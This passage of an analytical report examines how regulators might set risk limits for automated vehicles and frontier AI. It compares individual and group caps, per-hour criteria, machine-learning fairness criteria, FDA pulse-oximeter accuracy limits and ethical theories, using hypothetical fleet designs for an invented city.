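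Releasing updates gradually would therefore make the limit achievable, but only if the operator noticed the fault during the trial. In 30 days, the 2% of vehicles with the faulty update would cause about one death among wheelchair users, compared with 0.1 normally. A single death could be chance, so the operator would need earlier signs, such as near misses or vehicles detecting wheelchairs late.

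A common-fault limit does not show who bears the risk. The 44 extra deaths would add about 89 per million to wheelchair users' risk in one month, which, together with their usual risk, nearly equals HSE's limit for a whole year. Spread across the 42 million adults in the 50 cities, the same number of deaths would raise each adult's risk by only about 1 per million. A regulator would therefore need individual limits as well, and these would also have to cover faults that nobody discovers.

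### The European Union's per-hour criterion

A footnote in EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour of operation" for the total risk from an automated vehicle, or one death per 10 million hours. The European Commission based this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The regulation is in force, and its March 2026 amendment left the footnote unchanged.

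The number is not binding. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this part of the draft and argued that authorities should set acceptable safety levels.

Suppose Design 1 consists of 400,000 vehicles that each operate for 500 hours a year, or 200 million hours in total. The criterion then allows 20 deaths a year. Design 1 passes with 7.65 pedestrian deaths. Human driving in the city, with 18.7 pedestrian deaths, would also pass if only pedestrian deaths counted, but the criterion covers other deaths too.

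The criterion does not account for who dies. If the 20 deaths were spread evenly over the city, each resident's risk would be 20 per million. If all 20 people killed were wheelchair users, the risk to each wheelchair user in the city would be 2,000 per million, or 20 times HSE's limit.

A per-hour criterion, like a rate per mile, permits more deaths as people use vehicles more. If operating hours doubled, the number of deaths allowed among the same residents would also double, to 40 a year. The criterion is useful for comparing vehicles, but it cannot limit anyone's yearly risk.

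The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk has a similar gap. It refers to an increase in the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar circumstances. This resembles a net-benefit test, except that a vehicle that only matched human driving would also pass. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear how manufacturers can address anything beyond net accident statistics in practice.

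In its guidance, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) acknowledges that the figure of one death per 10 million hours comes from accident data, so it does not reflect the performance of careful and competent drivers. Under the regulation, manufacturers are to consider that performance where data exist. JRC also considers it good practice to tighten acceptance criteria over time.

A manufacturer could fill part of the gap with calculations it may already make. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes estimating total risk by multiplying crash probability, consequences and exposure for each traffic scenario and combining the results. The manufacturer could do the same for each group, but it would need to know how often each group appears in each scenario and how badly a crash would injure its members. JRC notes that even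 breaking crash data down by driving conditions is difficult, and that datasets record severity differently.

### Proposals for frontier AI

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, raise the same questions about limits, but their risks are much harder to estimate. Many developers use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend also stating how much risk is acceptable and using that to help set capability thresholds. But they argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them, until risk estimates become more reliable.

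The paper discusses distribution only briefly. It notes that thresholds can take account of fairness, such as through stricter limits for US oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons. However, its own framework mainly weighs total harms against benefits, the cost of safety measures and uncertainty. It doesn't propose a limit for any particular group.

Koessler and colleagues' advice on baselines is still useful for comparing groups. They recommend measuring the risk that AI adds in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Under Design 1, risk rises by 50% for children (5 per million) and by 200% for wheelchair users (80 per million), so the percentages greatly understate the difference between the groups.

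They also warn about including competitors' systems in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. The same could happen with vehicles if each new operator took its baseline from streets that earlier fleets had made more dangerous for wheelchair users.

A more recent proposal comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who want a common minimum standard for all frontier developers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

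expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this for each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. In their illustrative estimate, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. About 73% of this would come from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud.

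The calculation distinguishes between types of attack and attacker, but not between groups of victims. It counts a pensioner's loss of $10,000 in savings the same as a bank's loss of $10,000. The proposal therefore shares the main weakness of a net-benefit test, which is that it cannot show whether harm falls on the people least able to bear it.

Anterola and colleagues also face the problem that F-N curves have with software faults. SB-53, a Californian law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by a figure of $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes, none of which would do that much damage alone, so the paper uses $1 billion only as a rough reference for yearly harm.

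The same method did not produce a usable limit for biological weapons because there was too little evidence. For AI that automates AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. This threshold measures the speed of development, not harm, so no one could divide it between groups.

### Harms other than death

HSE's limits of 100 and 1 per million have no obvious meaning for a broken leg, a wrongful arrest or a stolen pension. A regulator would need new limits and a new baseline for each harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting ones that are harder to measure, such as discrimination. They also recommend a larger safety margin for irreversible harms.

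One option is to combine different harms into a weighted total. If one death counted as much as ten serious injuries, a fleet that prevented one adult death could cause nine more serious injuries to children and still show a net benefit. Separate limits would prevent this. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes a process that could accommodate them, in which the assessor gives each risk its own acceptance criteria and then compares the risk with those criteria.

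The severity of an injury can also depend on the victim. A broken wrist is an inconvenience for many people, but someone who propels a wheelchair by hand may be unable to leave home until it heals. A limit on lost independence would give more weight to the wheelchair user's injury than a limit on the number of fractures would.

Many harms can happen to the same person repeatedly, so the yearly chance of being harmed at least once is not enough to measure a person's risk. For example, the National Physical Laboratory found that NEC's live facial recognition software made one false match per 6,000 people. At that rate, someone who passed a camera 250 times a year would have about a 4% chance of at least one false match, if each scan were independent.

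But the scans are not independent, because people's faces stay much the same. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist might trigger an alert every day, while most others never do. The hypothetical person for this system should therefore be someone who has such a resemblance. The regulator could limit how often the police may stop that person in a year, and require the operator to prevent further alerts once officers have established who the person is.

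## Using fairness criteria from machine learning as limits

Machine-learning researchers use tests called fairness criteria to check for unequal treatment of groups. Most of these criteria compare groups with each other, whereas a limit such as HSE's compares each person's risk with a fixed number. Researchers designed many of them for software that helps decide whom to hire, lend to or release on bail. Some don't work for a vehicle that may hit a pedestrian, but one is equivalent to a group cap.

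### Criteria for decisions about people

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. It assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. The share who later reoffend, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
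| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Selection rate (share of the group flagged) | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires equal error rates. In the formulas below, P is a share and the vertical bar means "among":

P(flagged | reoffends, group A) = P(flagged | reoffends, group B)

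P(flagged | does not reoffend, group A) = P(flagged | does not reoffend, group B)

The court's software satisfies both conditions, at 80% and 20%. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only the first. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) suggests using it where missed cases matter more than false alarms.

Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, means flagging the same share of each group:

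P(flagged | group A) = P(flagged | group B)

The software fails this test because it flags 50% of one group and 32% of the other. The court could pass the test by flagging 400 people in each group, but at least 200 of those flagged in group B would not reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the criterion as well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. US employment regulators use a relaxed version, the four-fifths rule.

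Calibration within groups applies to software that gives each person a probability, or score:

P(reoffends | score s, group A) = P(reoffends | score s, group B) = s

If 100 people in each group get a score of 70%, about 70 in each group should turn out to reoffend. If only 50 in group B did, a judge would have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. A related criterion, predictive parity, requires flagged people to be equally likely to reoffend in both groups. The court's software fails this criterion because 80% of flagged people reoffend in one group and 50% in the other.

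### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and that they were connected by an equation:

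false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who reoffend. If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates of reoffending, the tool's false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If 65% of the people rated high-risk in each group reoffended and the tool missed 35% of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate would be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. If a high-risk rating also added two years to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about three months longer on average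 than white defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. It considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same for people who don't. The paper's model assumes that the software is given the exact chance of reoffending for each combination of recorded characteristics. Real software has a harder task because it has to estimate these chances.

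The court example shows why the conditions conflict. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't, with both averages the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate:

- Group A: 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5, so x = 1 − y
- Group B: 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2, so x = (1 − y)/4

Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the software predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

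### When missed detections cause the harm

These conflicts matter much less for pedestrian detection. Every child on the road is someone the vehicle should detect, so children have no false positive rate. A false alarm happens when the vehicle mistakes a shadow for a person, and a shadow doesn't belong to any group. That leaves only the miss rate to compare. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, every group has a base rate of 100%, so their exception for equal base rates applies.

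The criteria conflict again when the vehicle predicts what people will do. If children step into the road more often than adults, their base rates differ, and imperfect predictions cannot satisfy all the criteria. But a false alarm usually just slows the vehicle for a few seconds, while failing to predict that a child will step out can kill the child. A regulator could therefore require equally reliable warnings and equal miss rates, and accept more false alarms for one group. Chouldechova's equation allows this combination. The regulator would still have to limit false alarms, because sudden braking can injure passengers.

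However, equal miss rates don't guarantee equal harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that equal false positive rates mean equal outcomes for the people affected if the consequences of each decision don't depend on the group. The same reasoning applies to missed detections, but with vehicles, the consequences of a miss do depend on the group. Under Design 1, wheelchair users have the same miss rate as adults but 24 times the risk of death.

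### Bounded group loss is a group cap

Two other criteria focus on how badly a system performs for each group. Both use a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an error is. One criterion selects the system whose worst-served group has the lowest average loss:

minimise, over all available systems, the largest value of E(loss | group)

E(loss | group) means the average loss among the group's members. Suppose system X misses 2% of adult pedestrians and 10% of child pedestrians, while system Y misses 4% of adults and 6% of children. The criterion selects Y because its highest miss rate for any group is 6%, compared with 10% for X. If 15% of pedestrians are children, Y misses more people overall, 4.3% compared with 3.2%.

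The other criterion, bounded group loss, sets an upper limit for each group:

E(loss | group) ≤ the bound for that group, for every group

With a bound of 8% for both groups, Y passes and X fails. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, describe how to train a model with the lowest overall loss that keeps every group within its bound. They point out that the criterion, unlike a requirement for equal losses, does not worsen performance for some groups to match the group that is hardest to predict.

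Bounded group loss becomes a risk limit if a person's loss is 1 when the fleet kills them during the year and 0 when it doesn't. The average loss in a group is then its group rate, and a bound of 100 per million for every group is a group cap at HSE's limit for the public.

Agarwal and colleagues also allow a different bound for each group. If each bound is set to that group's risk under human driving (20 per million for adults, 10 for children and 40 for wheelchair users), the same formula becomes a rule that no group may be worse off than under human driving. Minimising total loss within these bounds resembles the use of dose constraints in radiation protection.

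Deaths are too rare to train software on, so a developer would have to translate the cap into a miss rate. In the breakdown of Design 1's risks, an adult's yearly risk of death is 0.5 times the miss rate, and a wheelchair user's is 12 times the miss rate. To keep both risks within 100 per million, the vehicle may miss an adult in at most 1 in 5,000 dangerous encounters and a wheelchair user in at most 1 in 120,000. The same cap on the risk of death therefore requires a limit on the miss rate that is 24 times lower for wheelchair users.

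If no model can meet a group's bound, Agarwal and colleagues recommend collecting more data on that group or finding more informative features. For a vehicle, this might mean recording more wheelchair users or adding a sensor.

The criteria suit different kinds of system:

| Criterion | Decisions about people | Physical harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Useful where both kinds of error harm people, as in sentencing | Only the condition on miss rates applies, and it can hide unequal death rates |
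| Equal selection rates | Useful for sharing out benefits such as jobs | Little use, because the vehicle should detect everyone |
| Calibration within groups | Useful where officials act on scores | Helps the vehicle predict movement, but does not limit harm |
| Lowest error for the worst-served group | Useful for choosing between systems | Useful for choosing between designs, but does not show whether the best one is safe enough |
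| Bounded group loss | Useful for services that should work adequately for everyone, such as speech recognition | Directly suitable if the loss is death or injury |

### A fleet with perfect parity

Design 2, another hypothetical fleet for the same city, gives every group the same risk, 18 deaths per million a year, so it satisfies any criterion that requires equal rates across groups.

| Group | Human driving, risk per million | Design 1, risk per million | Design 2, risk per million | Design 2, expected deaths per year |
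|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 20 | 5 | 18 | 15.12 |
| Children | 10 | 15 | 18 | 2.7 |
| Wheelchair users | 40 | 120 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Whole city | 18.7 | 7.65 | 18 | 18 |

Design 2 kills 18 people a year, more than twice as many as Design 1 and almost as many as human drivers. It also puts children at 80% higher risk than human driving does. A regulator that required equal group rates would still approve Design 2 and reject Design 1.

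Wheelchair users have good reason to prefer Design 2, which cuts their risk from 120 to 18 per million. The criterion of the lowest risk for the worst-off group also favours it. Whether the extra deaths among adults and children are justified depends on whether that improvement requires them. If the developer could reduce wheelchair users' risk to 18 per million while leaving adults at 5 and children at 15, the city would have 6.63 deaths a year. Choosing Design 2 instead would cause 11.37 more deaths a year without reducing any group's risk.

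Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down": achieving equality by making better-off groups worse off without helping anyone else. They use the example of software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. With invented numbers, the process has two steps:

1. Among 1,000 Black patients who will develop cancer, the developer raises the number identified from 600 to 700 by flagging more borderline cases. More healthy patients have unnecessary scans, but this is usually much less harmful than missing a cancer.
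2. The developer cannot improve detection for Black patients further without an unacceptable number of false alarms. To close the remaining gap, it lowers the number identified among 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer from 800 to 700.

The second step leaves 100 more cancers undetected and does not help any Black patient.

Developers can level down without intending to. A parity criterion requires two numbers to match but does not set their value, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing decisions on borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and every group has such cases. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore often means improving results for one group and worsening them for the other.

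Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They could not tell from these results whether the losses were necessary. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues' study of computer vision, the field that includes pedestrian detection. In that study, most fairness methods narrowed the gap by making detection worse on average for every group.

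*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a method that adjusts decision thresholds to equalise error rates. The median drop in accuracy for the worst-off subgroup was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for other methods. On a measure that corrects for how the method sets its thresholds, the drop was about 6 points, and the whole population typically lost more accuracy than that subgroup did.

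Such losses are hard to see when developers report only the gap between groups, as they usually do. A gap that fell from 20 points to zero could mean that the worse-served group gained 20 points or that the better-served group lost 20. Publishing each group's rate before and after the change would show which happened.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach an acceptable level of performance for every group. These constraints have the same form as bounded group loss, so critics of parity within machine learning have proposed something close to HSE's individual limit.

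### Parity as a warning

The objection is only to enforcing parity. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that measuring gaps is useful as a warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways. Under Design 1, for example, comparing the groups would prompt the regulator to ask why children's risk is three times that of adults, even though both are well within a cap of 100 per million.

Comparing groups also guards against neglect, because a developer has little reason to keep reducing a small group's risk once that risk is below a fixed cap. Suppose successive updates cut adults' risk from 5 to 1 per million, while wheelchair users' risk stays at 90. The fleet meets the cap throughout, but the ratio between the two risks rises from 18 to 90. If the cause is that the developer has never collected enough images of wheelchairs, the remedy may be cheap. The ALARP duty would then require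 it, but someone has to notice the problem first.

A regulator could use parity to decide when to investigate. For example, if any group's rate were more than twice the lowest group's, the developer would have to explain the difference and show what it had done to reduce it. The regulator would need to exempt very low risks, because 0.5 per million is five times 0.1 per million, but the difference is hardly worth much effort. The regulator could also check every group's rate for increases, so that the developer would not be rewarded for narrowing the gap by making adults less safe.

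### Equal risk or equal improvement

A system may perform worse for one group because the task is harder for that group, a problem that researchers call infra-marginality. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) examines whether people still consider equal performance fair in such cases, using three options. For a system that is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another, these would correspond to 90% for both, 85% for both, or no change. The last option can be fair if the gap comes from the difficulty of the task.

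This defence is weaker for physical harm. A child behind a parked car is harder to detect than an adult, which explains a higher miss rate. That does not justify a higher death rate, because the vehicle can slow down wherever a child might be hidden.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proposes giving each group an equal share of the improvement that is possible for it:

relative improvement = (baseline risk − achieved risk) / (baseline risk − lowest achievable risk)

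The paper compares equalising relative improvement with a criterion that measures groups on an absolute scale. In one test of the absolute criterion, women got 58% of their possible improvement, but men's results were worse than the baseline. Men had only a third as much room to improve, so the criterion prioritised women. Equalising relative improvement avoided this kind of imbalance in all six cases the paper examined.

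The same thing could happen in the invented city. Suppose a developer could reduce wheelchair users' risk from 40 to 10 per million at best, and children's from 10 to 5, but could not do both at once. One version of the software gives both groups a risk of 12 per million. Another gives each group 80% of its possible reduction, leaving wheelchair users with a risk of 16 per million and children with 6.

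The first version has the lower risk for the worst-off group, but it leaves children less safe than human driving does. The version with equal relative improvement makes both groups safer than before and causes 1.06 deaths a year across the two groups, compared with 1.92.

Relative improvement is a poor limit on its own, because a group's risk could fall as far as possible and still be high. It also depends on an estimate of the lowest achievable risk, so a developer could make its results look better by claiming that little improvement was possible. Relative improvement is more useful for choosing between designs that already satisfy a group cap.

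### A numerical limit for pulse oximeters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a numerical parity criterion for pulse oximeters, a much simpler technology. These small devices, usually placed on a fingertip, use light to estimate blood oxygen saturation. Some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research showing that overestimated oxygen levels delayed treatment for darker-skinned patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

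FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance document issued on 7 January 2025, recommends that manufacturers test new devices as follows:

1. Recruit at least 150 healthy adults and divide them into three groups by skin tone, using levels 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 of the ten-level Monk scale. Each group should contain at least a quarter of the participants.
2. Lower the participants' blood oxygen under controlled conditions, so that the readings cover saturations from 70% to 100%.
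3. Collect at least 3,000 pairs of measurements, each consisting of an oximeter reading and a laboratory measurement of arterial blood.
4. Calculate the device's overall error and compare its average error between the groups.

At least half the people in the darkest group should also have very dark skin according to an instrument that measures colour. This prevents a manufacturer from filling the group with people who only just qualify.

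The device should meet an overall limit and a limit on group differences:

- The overall error, a root mean square that gives extra weight to large errors, must be below 3 percentage points.
- The largest difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups must be below 3.5 points at saturations from 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points above 85%.

The draft applies the same 3.5-point and 1.5-point limits to a second comparison, based on skin colour as measured by the instrument where the sensor touches the body. A device should pass all the tests with statistical confidence. If the measured gap at high saturations were 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.7, the device would fail, because the true gap could exceed 1.5. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by testing so few participants that its results are uncertain.

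Combining the two limits restricts levelling down. A manufacturer could close the gap by making readings less accurate for light-skinned people, but this would raise the overall error towards 3 points. However, a device could still meet both limits while overestimating everyone's oxygen saturation, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. If it overestimated by 2 points, with random errors of a further 2 points, its overall error would be about 2.8 points and there would be no gap between groups.

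The limits apply to measurement error, not to the number of patients harmed. The test also uses healthy adults, but many patients have poor circulation, which can make readings less accurate. In 2022, an FDA advisory panel concluded that poor circulation and other factors besides skin colour explained some of the difference in performance. For devices intended for children under 12, the draft recommends additional data from children.

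The guidance is still a draft, and even when final it would not be legally binding. Manufacturers could use another approach if it satisfied the law. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the pulse-oximeter guidance only as "under construction", outside the agency's two priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, so the FDA intends to publish it if resources permit. Until it does, the FDA's 2013 guidance remains in place.

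## Deciding when the criteria disagree

The four rules for setting limits can favour different designs. Suppose a developer offers the invented city a third fleet, Design 3, with a yearly risk of 8 deaths per million for adults and children and 30 per million for wheelchair users. It would cause 8.22 deaths a year, slightly more than Design 1 and far fewer than Design 2. In the table, the cap is HSE's limit of 100 per million, and a strict parity criterion requires that no group's rate be more than twice another's.

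| | Human driving | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, risk per million | 20 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Children, risk per million | 10 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| Wheelchair users, risk per million | 40 | 120 | 18 | 30 |
| Expected deaths per year | 18.7 | 7.65 | 18 | 8.22 |
| Net-benefit test | Baseline | Passes, with the lowest total | Passes | Passes |
| Group cap | Passes | Fails for wheelchair users | Passes | Passes |
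| Parity criterion (highest rate divided by lowest) | Fails (4) | Fails (24) | Passes (1) | Fails (3.75) |
| No-group-worse-off rule | Baseline | Fails for children and wheelchair users | Fails for children | Passes |

All three designs pass the net-benefit test, but a regulator that wanted the fewest deaths would choose Design 1. Only Design 1 exceeds the cap, only Design 2 meets the parity criterion, and only Design 3 satisfies the no-group-worse-off rule.

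Design 2 is the hardest to defend because it would cause 9.78 more deaths a year than Design 3, and only wheelchair users would be safer. The difficult choice is between Designs 1 and 3.

### The price of Design 3

Design 3 causes 2.52 more adult deaths a year than Design 1. It prevents 1.05 deaths among children and 0.9 among wheelchair users, or 1.95 in total. The city has 0.57 more deaths a year overall, or one extra death every 21 months.

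Whether that price is worth paying depends on how much weight the regulator gives to a death in the two smaller groups. The designs come out equal when:

weight × 1.95 = 2.52, so weight = 1.29

A regulator should prefer Design 3 if it counts the death of a child or wheelchair user as at least 1.29 adult deaths, and Design 1 if it counts all deaths equally.

### Saving the most lives

The case for Design 1 is that every death matters equally. The additional adults who die under Design 3 lose their lives, just as the children it saves would have. Each adult's risk rises by only 3 per million because there are so many adults, but that doesn't make the deaths any less bad.

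This argument is stronger if the fairer design takes longer to develop. In a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves argued that automated vehicles should enter service as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, cite an estimate that this policy would prevent 500,000 more road deaths over fifty years than a more cautious one.

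Suppose Design 1 is ready now, but Design 3 needs two more years. If the city waits, human drivers will kill 22.1 more people in that time than Design 1 would. Waiting would prevent 3.1 deaths among children and wheelchair users but lead to 25.2 more adult deaths. To justify the delay, a death in the smaller groups would have to count as much as 8.1 adult deaths, rather than 1.29. The choice may depend more on whether Design 3 already exists than on moral weights.

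Koopman and Widen object to deploying immature vehicles for the sake of future safety, because it puts present road users at risk to benefit later ones, and nobody knows when or whether that benefit will arrive. This is a good objection to deploying vehicles that are still more dangerous than human drivers, but it has less force against Design 1, which would prevent 11 deaths in its first year.

### Claims that totals cannot override

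Under contractualism, a moral theory, small benefits to many people cannot be added up to outweigh a serious burden on one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an action is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf. Killing one person to spare ten million others slight discomfort would therefore be wrong, because none of the ten million has an objection as strong as the victim's.

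Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a person's objection by the risk they face before anyone is harmed. An adult can object that Design 3 adds 3 per million to their yearly risk, while a wheelchair user can object that Design 1 adds 90 per million. Although adults outnumber wheelchair users 84 to 1, the wheelchair user has the stronger objection, which is a clear argument for Design 3.

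But ignoring how many people are affected can do great harm. A wheelchair user's risk is 12 per million lower under Design 2 than under Design 3, while everyone else's is 10 per million lower under Design 3. If the strongest individual claim always won, the city would have to choose Design 2 and accept almost ten more deaths a year. A contractualist could reply that 12 is too close to 10 to settle the matter, since under Scanlon's principle an objection is unreasonable when every alternative would impose "much greater burdens" on others.

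*Ex post* contractualists consider the person who will eventually be harmed and do not discount the harm because it was unlikely. Endörfer gives the example of people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being injured by falling aircraft parts, but there are ten million of them, so someone will almost certainly be hurt. On this view, that person's objection outweighs any passenger's wish to travel, which seems to rule out aviation. In the city, this approach gives little guidance, because someone dies under every design and under human driving.

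Endörfer's solution is to compensate people for the serious harm they foreseeably suffer from an activity that benefits others, not just for the small risk they faced. A regulator could make this a condition of approving any fleet, though it would do little for people who are killed.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians do add up benefits, but they give more weight to benefits for people whose lives go worse overall. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, uses a simulation based on US data to compare this approach with utilitarianism, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight. The simulation estimates the value of slightly reducing a person's current risk of death. In one version, the results for middle-income people, relative to a 40-year-old, are:

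| Age | Utilitarian value | Prioritarian value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both methods give more weight to young people because they have more life to lose. The prioritarian method gives them still more because someone who dies young has had less well-being over their lifetime.

The simulation starts at age 20, but these figures suggest that a child's death would count for more than 1.29 times a 40-year-old's. If wheelchair users were 60 on average and other adults 40, wheelchair users' deaths would count for less, and a child's death would have to count for about twice a 40-year-old's for Design 3 to be preferred. The prioritarian value is already that high at age 20, so the prioritarian method would probably favour Design 3, but the utilitarian method might not.

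Giving extra weight to the worse off does not necessarily protect people at high risk. In Adler's model, a higher risk of death in the current year gives a person no extra weight. Under both methods, reducing someone's risk also counts for more if that person is better off now or will be in future, because they have more to lose. Only past disadvantage raises a person's priority, and only under the prioritarian method. If an assessor assumed that wheelchair users had less well-being than other people, both methods could give their deaths less weight. This is a good reason not to rely on a weighted total to protect them.

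### Limits that ignore how many people are at risk

Adler judges a policy by adding up its effects on everyone, and has criticised limits on individual risk for ignoring how many people are exposed. Reducing wheelchair users' risk under Design 1 from 120 to 100 per million, as the cap requires, would prevent 0.2 deaths a year. Reducing adults' risk from 5 to 4 per million would prevent 0.84 deaths a year, but the cap does not require it.

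Individual risk can also depend on how an assessor classifies people. If risk means the frequency of deaths among people in similar circumstances, the assessor has to decide who counts as similar. A wheelchair user's risk might be 120 per million when grouped with all wheelchair users, but 840 per million when grouped with those whose chairs the software rarely recognises. The alternative is a Bayesian probability, which expresses how strongly all the available evidence supports an outcome.

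These are strong objections to using an individual limit alone. HSE's framework avoids the problem with numbers because its societal limit and its ALARP duty both depend on how many people are at risk. But an individual limit is partly meant to ignore numbers. Wheelchair users are 1% of the city, so a rule that protected them in proportion to their numbers would protect them very little.

### Harm concentrated in one group

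Koopman uses the term "risk hot spots" for patterns of incidents that share a feature, such as the type of victim. In a variant of the school-bus example, he imagines that US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child in a school zone, hit by a speeding vehicle that has just run a red light. He expects the public to care more about the 10,000 children killed than about the 30,000 lives saved.

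Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it. He doubts that the public would accept 40 horrific crashes that no human driver would have caused, even if deaths fell from 40,000 to 40.

These are predictions about public acceptance, which is not the same as moral justification. The school-zone example also combines harm to children with reckless driving, so it's unclear whether people would object to the harm or the recklessness. Design 1 is a better test of whether people object to the distribution of harm, because its vehicles can put children at greater risk without breaking any traffic laws.

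Koopman's argument against a single safety score is more persuasive. To calculate one, someone has to decide how many passenger deaths are as bad as one pedestrian death, and whether a child counts for more. Safety gains for one group can then offset losses for another. He therefore prefers separate requirements, including that no identifiable group of road users should face a substantive increase in risk.

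Setting separate thresholds still means trading some deaths for others, even if nobody calculates how many. A regulator that rejects Design 1 in favour of Design 3 accepts 2.52 adult deaths to prevent 1.95 other deaths. Publishing those figures would let people judge whether the threshold was worth it.

A real cluster of incidents can also be hard to interpret. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The area is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, so robotaxis there probably meet fire engines more often. The cluster does not show that the software performed worse there, but companies had chosen to keep testing where robotaxis were more likely to interfere with emergency services.

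### Who may be put at risk

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey proposes that developers program vehicles to spread the risks of the road equally, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Berkey counts reducing total harm as such a reason, even if some people don't benefit. Taken literally, this proposal favours Design 1 over Design 3, because Design 1 causes 0.57 fewer deaths a year.

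Berkey expects equalising risk and minimising total harm to conflict rarely. In one example, a bus driver swerves into the path of an automated car on a cliff road. If the car continues, the bus has a 90% chance of going over the edge with 31 people on board, so about 28 deaths are expected. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% risk of death. Hitting the wall minimises total harm. It also tends to equalise risk, because people don't know in advance whether they will be in the car or on the bus.

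That reasoning doesn't apply when software works less well for a recognisable group. Wheelchair users know in advance that Design 1 is more dangerous for them. Berkey allows for exceptions where the same people regularly lose out, but expects such cases to be unusual.

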